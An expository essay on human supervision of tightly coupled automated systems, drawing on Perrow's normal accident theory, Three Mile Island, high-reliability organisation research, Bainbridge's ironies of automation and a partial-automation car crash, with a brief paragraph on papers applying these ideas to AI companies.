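# Tightly Coupled Systems and the Difficulty of Human Supervision, from Control Rooms to Semi-Automated Cars

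## Tight coupling, supervision and takeover: the basic ideas

In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part reaches the others faster than people can work out what is happening. Engineers often automate such systems and assign a person to supervise the automation and step in when it fails. Power station control rooms and airliner cockpits work this way and, more recently, so do ordinary cars. A partially automated car steers itself along a motorway and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver has little to do. When the automation cannot handle a situation, the driver must take over within seconds.

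The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving in hands-free mode in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Chevrolet ahead of it swung into the next lane to avoid a stationary Honda. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered, and the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (about 33 metres per second), killing the Honda's driver.

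Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden, unnecessary braking affects the surrounding traffic. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, acts only when the radar and camera together give high confidence that there is a hazard. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect that much confidence in conditions like these. It was therefore up to the driver to brake, but the NTSB found that the driver's attention was on the car's infotainment system.

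### Systems made of people and equipment

The driver's inattention is part of the explanation, but the design choices around it matter too. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph rule. The US government had issued no guidance on how manufacturers should build partial automation. A *sociotechnical system* consists of the equipment, people, procedures and organisations that jointly produce an outcome, so an analyst has to consider them together. The sociologist Charles Perrow writes in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment of such a system can all fail. Human factors research, the study of how people and equipment fit together, had reached a similar view from the engineering side. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and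 Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, describe an earlier generation of that research as having treated human and machine as one control loop whose parts could not usefully be analysed separately.

### Coupling and complexity

Perrow sorts systems by two properties. One is coupling, meaning how much slack, delay or substitution there is between the parts. Organisation researchers were already familiar with the idea that coupling comes in degrees. Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, recalls criticising systems theorists in 1974 for treating interdependence as a constant when it varies. His example was educational organisations, whose parts often have only weak and infrequent ties. Perrow contrasts the two ends of the scale as follows.

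| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Steps follow a fixed sequence | The order of steps can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Alternative methods are available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and personnel | Slack in resources is possible |
| Buffers and redundancies exist only where designers put them | Buffers and redundancies happen to be available |
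| Substitutions are few, and designers must provide for them | Substitutes happen to be available |

The last two rows bear directly on supervision. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise because they can usually find something or someone to do the job. In a tightly coupled system, the only help available in an emergency is help that a designer planned for, and this applies to help from the human supervisor too.

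Perrow's other property is how parts interact. In a *linear* system, a failure affects the next steps in a known sequence. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand.

| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
|---|---|
| Parts lie close together | Parts are apart in space |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
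| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

A common-mode connection is a component that serves several others, so its failure disables all of them at once. Information is indirect when operators cannot observe the process itself and have to infer its state from instruments. Interconnected subsystems can be quite ordinary. Perrow mentions chemical plants that use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves energy but also means that trouble at one stage can spread to the other.

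The two properties vary independently, and Perrow gives an example of each of the four combinations. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, so a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A dam is also linear, but tightly coupled, so people can understand what has broken but may be unable to stop it from bringing down the rest. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Many unexpected things happen there, but few do lasting damage, because the institution can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Failures there can combine in ways that puzzle the operators and spread before they work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a *system accident* or *normal accident*, as opposed to the failure of a single component, and he holds that systems of this type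 cannot avoid such accidents altogether.

A system's place in this scheme can change. Perrow writes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Designers therefore have some choice over how tightly a system is coupled, and they often accept tighter coupling in exchange for efficiency.

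Cars do not appear on Perrow's chart, but his lists are easy to apply to the one in San Antonio. At 75 mph on a motorway, there is no time for delay, the only buffer is the gap ahead, and only the driver can substitute for the automation. The car also has some interactive complexity. Its cruise control and emergency braking are separate functions, but both depend on the car's sensors to recognise a stopped vehicle as a hazard, which amounts to a common-mode connection. A driver would therefore be partly wrong to think of the emergency braking as an independent second line of defence.

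### Supervisory control

Engineers call it *supervisory control* when a machine controls a process from moment to moment while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The term comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directions and receives summaries from them. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, the computer "closes a control loop", meaning it measures the state of the process, acts on it, measures the effect and acts again, without waiting for the person. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the automatic doors from closing.

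According to the 1984 workshop, systems needed a person because people were far better than any computer at managing non-routine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down the equations and criteria for situations they had not foreseen. In the nuclear plants of the time, electronics triggered the main emergency safeguards when readings became extreme. Operators took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

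Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. In a short later essay, Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. To follow a single takeover from beginning to end, a slightly different division is more useful. It leaves out learning, which mostly happens between one event and the next, and it separates noticing from monitoring, because a person can watch a display or a road and still miss the change that matters. The supervisor's tasks are then, in order:

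1. Set the goal, such as a speed and a lane, and start the automation.
2. Monitor the process and the automation.
3. Notice a deviation from what should be happening.
4. Diagnose it, at least far enough to know what to do.
5. Intervene, by correcting the automation or by taking over from it.
6. Hand control back once the situation is normal again.

Diagnosis comes before intervention. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a textbook chapter, explains why using the example of a person who works through "a talented assistant". That person must estimate the state of the system before they can judge whether the assistant needs help.

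That estimate is hard for the supervisor to make. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that nobody can be aware of everything happening in the process, because it is complex and the automation acts partly on its own. The layers between the person and the process hide the detail. This is efficient in normal operation, but in abnormal operation, when the detail suddenly matters, it can make the state of the system very difficult to assess. Sheridan and Hennessy's ideal design would give the supervisor the information a decision requires and no more, in its most understandable form, with alerts to failures and suggestions for what to do.

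### Situation awareness and the loop

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A motorway driver with situation awareness sees a lorry's indicator, understands that the lorry is about to pull out and expects to have to slow down.

A person is *out of the loop* when they no longer control a process and have lost track of it, which makes them slower or worse at resuming control. The loop is the cycle of observing, acting and checking the effect. Automation takes over this cycle, which a driver steering by hand repeats continuously.

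### Who watches the road

The usual scale for describing how a driver and a car's automation divide the work comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation under all conditions. Three levels matter for takeover, and they differ in who watches the road and who is the *fallback*, the one who must deal with the situation when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

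| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The car | The driver, throughout | The driver, at any moment |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, under set conditions | The car | The person in the driver's seat, when the car asks |
| 4, high automation | The car, under set conditions | The car | The car |

The San Antonio Ford was a Level 2 car. In a chart for the public, SAE (2021) tells drivers at that level, "You must constantly supervise these support features". This duty remains even where the manufacturer permits drivers to take their hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the person may look away but must drive after a *takeover request*, the car's signal to resume control. According to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the edition SAE issued jointly with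 the International Organization for Standardization, the car may simply stop in its lane if the person does not respond. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe state without requiring anyone to take over.

These levels describe expected roles. SAE states explicitly that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. This rule is sensible for a classification because manufacturers and courts can use it to determine who was supposed to do what. But no classification can establish whether people are able to do what their role demands.

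### Enough time for the tasks?

The evidence in the sections that follow bears on one question: can a person do the supervisor's tasks in the time that the system allows? In a car that time is the *time budget*, which runs from the takeover request, or from the first visible sign of danger, to the moment of collision or loss of control. For a takeover to succeed,

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to intervene ≤ time budget.

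The inequality is a simplification, because the tasks overlap and because a driver can act in time and still do the wrong thing. But it shows where design can help. A warning reduces the time needed to notice a problem, a good display reduces the time needed to diagnose it, and a lower speed or longer-range sensors increase the time available. The inequality also shows how Levels 2 and 3 differ. A Level 3 driver gets a request to take over but may have been reading, and has to rebuild situation awareness from nothing. A Level 2 driver should already have that awareness, but may have to detect a *silent failure*, one that comes with no warning. Operators can run out of time even when a process takes hours, if diagnosis takes longer, as happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

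Several kinds of evidence exist, and each is incomplete. Accident histories and crash investigations deal with real consequences, but Perrow observes that nobody investigates the plants where the same conditions were present and no accident followed. Crash records also have gaps. The NTSB reports that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Researchers can study real tasks by analyzing operators' work, observing pilots or watching drivers on public roads, but they cannot make failures happen on demand in those settings. They can do so in a simulator, though Sheridan and Hennessy warn of the cost and of the training that participants need. They can also do so in a small laboratory task, but it may leave out the conditions that matter in a full-scale system. Tests of remedies such as alerts and driver monitoring share the limits of whichever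 setting they use.

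## What accident histories show: Perrow's theory and its critics

Perrow built his theory on one accident, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the plant could no longer cool the unit's reactor, and more than half of the core melted. Most of the automatic safeguards started on time, and trained operators were at the control panel throughout. The case became central to the study of supervision because the operators' intervention made the accident worse.

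### Three Mile Island, step by step

The plant had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor core. That heat boiled the water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, normally half full of water and half full of steam, cushioned the primary circuit against shocks. *Book Review*, a set of university course notes on Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, lists four failures that began the accident:

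1. The pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false control signal. The turbine shut down, and the secondary circuit stopped carrying heat away.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against closed valves. Workers had shut the valves for maintenance two days earlier and had not reopened them. The operator checked that the pumps were running, which they were.
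3. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The reactor shut itself down, although a core goes on producing heat for days afterwards. When the pressure had dropped far enough, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.
4. An indicator on the control panel showed the relief valve as closed.

All of this took thirteen seconds. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four failures had happened before, and that operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. The indicator failure was the new one. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant had installed the indicator after an earlier failure of the relief valve. It showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a command to close, and nothing on the panel showed directly whether the valve had closed.

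The operators found the closed emergency valves after about eight minutes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, tags hanging on the panel had covered the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The relief valve stayed open for well over two hours, and about a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped through it.

During that time the instrument readings were correct but misleading. As pressure fell, the plant's high-pressure injection pumps came on automatically to add water. No instrument measured the water level in the core itself, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser. As water in the core turned to steam, the pressuriser level rose even though the core was losing water. The operators therefore saw low pressure but a high, rising water level. They had been trained to avoid "going solid", or letting the pressuriser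 fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a shock could break the pipes. So they cut back the injection. In 1979 the President's Commission on the accident found that they had reduced it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. It concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

The operators had other information but could not easily use it. So many alarms were sounding that they had to switch some off. The computer printout ran up to an hour and a half late. An operator later testified that they had attributed a brief spike in reactor pressure to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed, and Perrow credits this with preventing the whole core from melting.

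Four failures occurred within thirteen seconds, too quickly for anyone to diagnose them. The operators then had a long period in which leaving the pumps running would have saved the core, but they misunderstood the state of the plant throughout. Tight coupling explains why the accident began so quickly, but complexity had more to do with why the operators stayed confused for so long.

The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame the operators. According to Perrow, the President's Commission criticised everyone but named the operators' inappropriate actions as the major cause. The Essex Corporation, which studied the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attributed the same errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training. Perrow concluded in his book that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in the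 essay *High reliability organizations* (2019).

He reaches this verdict because the operators had to decide whether to cut back the injection before they could know what kind of coolant loss they were facing, and so before they could know that cutting back was wrong. He calls this a "retrospective error". Two other events support him. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a relief valve stick in the same way, and they also cut back the injection. Their plant was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the stuck valve before the core was damaged. After Three Mile Island, the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, sent out instructions that favoured keeping the injection on. Operators at another plant followed them a few months later, with dangerous results, and the instructions moved back towards the old ones. It is hard to say that the Three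 Mile Island operators should have known better when the experts could not write a rule that was right in every case.

### Why Perrow thinks some accidents are inevitable

From this case and others, Perrow drew a general argument about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Any part can fail, including the procedures and the operators.
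2. In a complex system, two or more failures, even small ones, can interact in ways that nobody anticipated. The possible combinations are almost limitless, so no training programme can cover them.
3. Operators cannot understand such an interaction at once, and tight coupling spreads the trouble while they are still trying.
4. Safeguards such as backups and alarms reduce some risks, but they also add parts and connections, and therefore complexity.
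5. Some accidents in these systems are therefore inevitable, even if they are rare.

Critics have attacked the fourth premise most. Without it, an engineer could keep adding safeguards until the remaining risk was negligible. Some accidents do fit the premise. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Examples like this show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards cause as many accidents as they prevent.

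Calling system accidents "inevitable" also leaves open how often they will happen. If every plant has the same small chance *p* of a system accident each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident in *n* plant-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is. With 400 plants, a yearly chance of one in a thousand per plant would mean an accident about every two and a half years, while a chance of one in a million would mean one about every 2,500 years. Perrow's premises are compatible with both rates, but most people would accept only the second.

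In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the US nuclear industry before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the following five years. This forecast is difficult to score because he did not define "serious" and combined accidents with near accidents. A short commentary, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, objects on logical grounds that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cannot produce an accident until some event sets it off. Reducing the number of small failures will therefore reduce accidents even if the design stays the same.

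Perrow himself limits the theory's scope. He writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents. Designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. He thinks such ordinary accidents are far more common than system accidents, and blames them partly on pressure to produce and a tendency to leave the public to bear the risk.

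Perrow's policy proposals cover systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He argues that society should abandon some of them, scale others back sharply, or redesign them completely to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. For plants that stay open, he suggests making owners pay the full cost of accidents, moving the plants away from cities, and separating hazards from one another. For instance, he sees no engineering need to keep pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors.

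### The dilemma of control

Perrow's theory also tries to explain why supervising these systems is so hard to organise. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move quickly and in a fixed order, and only the top of the organisation has a complete view of the system. If people in one part act on their own initiative, they change the conditions that people in other parts face. The safest arrangement is for experts to plan the response in advance and for everyone to carry it out immediately, without discussion.

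Complexity, by contrast, calls for giving the people closest to the process freedom to investigate, depart from the procedure and try something else. No one can write a procedure for an interaction that no one has imagined. The people closest to the process have the best chance of understanding how several small failures have combined, because they can see details that a summary leaves out.

A system with only one of the two properties can be organised in the way that suits it. The operators of a dam can follow a central plan, and the departments of a university can make their own decisions. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local decision-making, and Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for an organisation to combine them. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers, though he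 conceded that immediate, centralised responses had advantages. He saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

At Three Mile Island, the operators followed a standard rule about the pressuriser, and following it uncovered the core. More discretion would have allowed them to do the right thing, but they would still have had to work out what that was. Discretion is useful only to someone who understands the situation, and according to Perrow some plant staff and visiting experts took a day or more to realise that the core had suffered significant damage.

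The dilemma remains under automation. The machine can carry out the fast, prescribed responses, while the human supervisor handles the situations that designers did not foresee. Those situations require time to think, and a tightly coupled system allows very little.

### Organisations with good records

In the late 1980s, a group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick looked instead for organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, and studied how they managed it. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations*. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the cases behind the research as two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the management of electricity grids, and fire-fighting teams.

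The researchers found people who knew their technology extremely well and worried about becoming complacent. On the carriers, at least three people shared control over setting the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversaw them. Despite the Navy's strict chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could call off a landing. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they solved it or someone better able to solve it took over. Because these organisations could not accept accidents as a way of learning, they learned from simulations, stories and other people's experience.

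The researchers drew a list of practices from such observations. Leaders give priority to both safety and performance, and the whole organisation agrees on these goals. Equipment and staff have backups. People train constantly and study near misses as well as accidents. Weick and his colleagues described the attitude behind these practices under five headings: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise.

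The strength of this research is its answer to Perrow's dilemma. In Weick's account, training and a shared culture provide much of the coordination that would otherwise come from central control. Everyone has learned the same priorities and emergency responses, so people on the spot can act immediately and still act consistently with one another, while the chain of command remains in place behind them. If this is right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, because everyone is taught the same things but people on the spot make the decisions. The organisations' records also lend the research some support. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not. If the answer is in the tens of thousands, luck seems a strained explanation.

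### Sagan's test

For a book published in 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan collected cases of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and asked how well each of the two theories explained them. High-reliability theory predicts effective training, a strong priority on safety and an organisation that learns from its mistakes.

According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found little of this. Training was ineffective. The organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw made matters worse. Production pressure, a macho culture and the interests of groups within the system took priority over safety. Sagan concluded that high-reliability theory was weaker than Perrow's, to which he added two elements. The first is *bounded rationality*, the limit on how much information people and organisations can process, which is especially serious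 where much is uncertain. The second is conflict between groups, each with its own reasons for hiding a mistake or protecting a budget. In later work he argued that backup devices may do more harm than good.

This summary comes from Perrow, whose theory the comparison favoured. Leveson and colleagues, however, point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. They write that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the country had been or how well its defences had worked.

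Sagan's test is better evidence about practices than about outcomes. The nuclear weapons system had the kind of record that high-reliability researchers look for, but Sagan found that it lacked many of the practices they recommend. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an organisation follows those practices, or that the practices produced the record.

### The engineers' reply

Dulac and colleagues, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think the two sides have been discussing different kinds of system. In their view, the high-reliability researchers studied organisations that were neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and strictly limits what passes between them. It also keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. In peacetime,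 an aircraft carrier can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves reported that staff had nearly full knowledge of their technology, which is almost the opposite of interactive complexity. On this reading, these organisations' good safety records support Perrow, because designers had loosened the coupling.

This reply is risky because if critics can reclassify any safe system as loosely coupled after seeing its record, no evidence could count against the theory. The engineers avoid this problem with air traffic control because they can point to specific features, such as sectors and separation distances, that exist regardless of the accident record.

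Leveson and colleagues also explain why the sailor's authority to stop a landing works. The sailor can call off a landing but cannot order one, and an aircraft that climbs away over open sea is almost always safe, so the decision requires no knowledge of the wider system. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near misses. The pilot still needs the freedom to break off, but the airport has to make it safe through its runway layout and procedures. This narrows the high-reliability answer to Perrow's dilemma. People on the spot can act quickly and on their own authority when they can reach a safe state without knowing what everyone else is doing. Otherwise, training and culture cannot give them the information they need.

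The engineers' main complaint against Perrow is that he treats redundancy, the duplication of parts and checks, as the only way to make a system safer. They agree with him that redundancy adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks. NASA launched Challenger partly because its managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed, and the failure of the first caused the second to fail as well. But engineers have other methods:

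- They can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one.
- They can remove unnecessary complexity, or separate parts that do not need a connection.
- They can fit interlocks, which make a dangerous action physically impossible.
- They can give connectors different shapes and colours so that nobody can wire them wrongly.
- They can limit the damage without predicting the cause, in the way that lifeboats help whatever has sunk the ship.

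Several of these safety measures make a system simpler, so the fourth premise of Perrow's argument does not hold in general. It therefore no longer follows that accidents are inevitable in a given industry, because the risk depends on the design of each plant. Perrow's 1981 article gives the example of the Babcock & Wilcox design, in which the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with about 15 and 30 minutes in two designs by other firms. The Babcock & Wilcox reactor had a commercial advantage because it could keep running when the turbine shut down. After the accident, the company gave up that advantage and made the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

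It is less clear how far this refutes Perrow, since one of his own recommendations was to redesign systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He and his critics disagree mainly about how often this is feasible. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they offer little evidence of how often, and they accept that tightly coupled designs tend to be more efficient and to do more. As they say, how much efficiency to give up for safety is a moral and political question as well as a technical one.

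The engineers also think that both theories pay too much attention to component failures. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost during its descent. The spacecraft's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, and a backup for either would not have helped. Such cases are especially difficult for a human supervisor because there is no broken part to find.

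### Measuring complexity and coupling

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's chart of industries does not match their accident records. Commercial aircraft appear in its most dangerous corner but have very few accidents, while mining and manufacturing, which he places lower, have many. This criticism is partly mistaken, because Perrow predicts system accidents, and he attributes most accidents in mining and manufacturing to the failure of single components. The critics also count chemical plants as manufacturing, although his chart lists them separately and he treats them as complex. Their stronger objection is that the chart gives every system in an industry the same position, even though nuclear plants, for example, differ in design. They add that it compares industries with very different hazards. A teddy bear factory may be as complex as a refinery, but it does not carry the same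 risk of explosion.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins raised a more basic objection, that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Perrow gives lists of features and examples but no scale, so two analysts could classify the same plant differently and neither could show the other was wrong.

Perrow had admitted part of the problem in a footnote to his book, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce. He wrote that he might have judged how complex and coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart would fit those accidents because he had drawn it to fit them. He called for tests with stricter concepts and on systems he had not used. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he cited one such test, a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker. He judged that it measured complexity and coupling effectively and supported the theory. Comparing cases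 within one industry also reduces the problem of unlike hazards, but a study of one industry cannot by itself justify where the chart places other systems.

Another explanation is that most major accidents, including Three Mile Island, result from bad management, especially the failure to get information to the people who need it. Much of the evidence for this comes from Perrow's own article. Before the accident, an engineer at another utility had written a report describing almost exactly the same sequence of events. The NRC received it in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. After the Davis-Besse incident, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment, but it sat in the customer service department for months. When a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at a water cooler, the manager said something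 like "no problem" and hurried off, and the colleague was unsure which problem he meant. The company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, any of which might have turned out to be the important one. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox disagreed with the memo because they feared that its advice would cause plants to go solid. Operators also could have applied the warning only if they had recognised which kind of accident they were in. This last point is strong, but the argument from numbers is weaker, because the memo concerned a specific error that operators had already made at a real plant, and the people who wrote it kept asking for an answer. Engineers had therefore foreseen at least one of the interactions at Three Mile Island, and the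 organisation had not acted on what they knew.

### How much can accident histories prove?

Accident histories have a major advantage over other evidence because they record real emergencies in great detail. Babcock & Wilcox's log of Three Mile Island, for example, is accurate to a tenth of a second. No experimenter could ethically create such an event. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that trained people, in a plant with many safeguards, can misread a situation for hours.

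It is much harder to use these histories to explain why accidents happen in general, because Perrow chose cases that had ended badly and the high-reliability researchers chose organisations where things had gone well. Neither systematically compared similar organisations with different results.

Hindsight affects investigators as well as readers. Perrow mentions a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that inspectors from the US workplace safety agency declared very safe shortly before it had a toxic leak. When they returned, they called it an accident waiting to happen. The plant had probably changed very little between the two visits, but the inspectors now knew what to look for.

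Many investigators also have interests at stake. Perrow observed in 1981 that owners prefer to describe an accident as a freak event, for which nobody is liable, or as a single fault that they can repair. Babcock & Wilcox gave the second kind of explanation after Three Mile Island, saying that the operators should have followed correct procedures. Blaming operators is cheap, because a company can retrain or replace them without redesigning anything. The same problem arises with drivers in car crash investigations. Perrow was not neutral either, since he wanted some of the plants he studied to close.

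Finally, these histories rarely provide accident rates. *Book Review* notes that at the time of Three Mile Island, the world had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 were from reactors of that size. That was far too little to estimate the frequency of a rare event. High-reliability research has a similar gap. Dulac and colleagues remark that it is hard to think of an organisation that would not qualify as highly reliable under Roberts's criterion, because one can imagine a catastrophe at almost every moment of hazardous work. They recommend counting accidents per unit of activity instead, and say that aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate by that measure.

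Counting only disasters can also understate the danger, because a record without catastrophes may partly reflect luck. After Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They did not become disasters because a necessary condition was missing, such as an unfavorable wind or a population living nearby.

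### Organisations that build AI

Several papers from 2026 apply these theories to AI development. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and argue that competitive pressure is leading AI companies to accept growing risks as normal. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that disasters result from unforeseeable interactions. They say that people usually knew of the hazards and did not act, and that AI developers are repeating the pattern by testing models instead of whole systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) borrows principles from high-reliability research as rules of conduct for AI safety researchers. All three papers argue by analogy. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge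 that what they observe in AI companies also fits organisations that are learning and adapting, and that "consistency is not proof". They propose testing whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety information or to competitors' moves, which would help separate the two explanations.

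## What the analysis of operators' work shows: Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied people doing ordinary industrial work, rather than accidents, and asked what they needed to know and remember. In *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), she then asked what happens to those abilities when a machine does the work and the person stays on to supervise it. She argued that the supervisor needs skills and knowledge that only someone still controlling the process can maintain.

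### What furnace controllers keep in mind

Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied people who divided electricity among five steel furnaces. The electricity board allowed the steelworks a fixed amount each half-hour and charged heavy penalties for exceeding it, but leaving power unused meant making less steel. Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, in which some stages needed a lot of power and others none. Controllers made only nine or ten adjustments an hour, too few to reveal much about their thinking. So experienced operators and university students ran a simulation of the furnaces while thinking aloud.

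When power use was within limits, the experienced operators reviewed the furnaces one by one, noting the stage each had reached and predicting the next change. If consumption was too high but a furnace was about to stop drawing power, they could leave the supply alone, because consumption would even out over the half-hour. Beginners reacted to the excess itself and learned only slowly to take future events into account. The experienced operators kept a running picture of what would happen next and what they would do about it, and had often half made their next decision before they needed it.

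Bainbridge acknowledges that thinking aloud gives an incomplete and possibly unreliable record. The two groups also differed little on measures of how they controlled the power. The study therefore gives better evidence of a difference in how experienced people think than of any improvement in results from thinking that way. An operator's mental picture could also go out of date. An operator who had planned a power cut might go ahead with it even after a change on another furnace had made it unnecessary. Nobody in the study took over from an automatic controller, so applying the findings to automation requires an inference.

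### The job the designer leaves

Bainbridge's 1983 argument starts with designers who consider the operator unreliable and want to remove them from the system. Designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. Designers' errors can also be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge gives no figures for these errors because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret.

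One task automation leaves to operators is taking over by hand. In several earlier studies, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners made the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge adds that manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may control the process like a beginner. If the process then behaves oddly, they may not know whether the cause is a fault or their own last correction. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal.

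The studies she cites compared beginners with experts. She cites no source for the fading itself and does not say how fast it happens. The rate matters in practice because an annual refresher would be enough if skill lasts for years, but operators would need to practise on every shift if it fades within weeks.

Knowledge of the process raises a similar problem. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault has to work out a response from an understanding of how the process behaves. According to Bainbridge, people develop this understanding only by using it and seeing the results, and can recall it efficiently only if they use it often. She supports this by appealing to readers' experience, asking them to consider a subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators,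 which later generations would not have. If that was right, a plant could run well for years after automation while unfamiliar faults became harder to handle as those operators retired.

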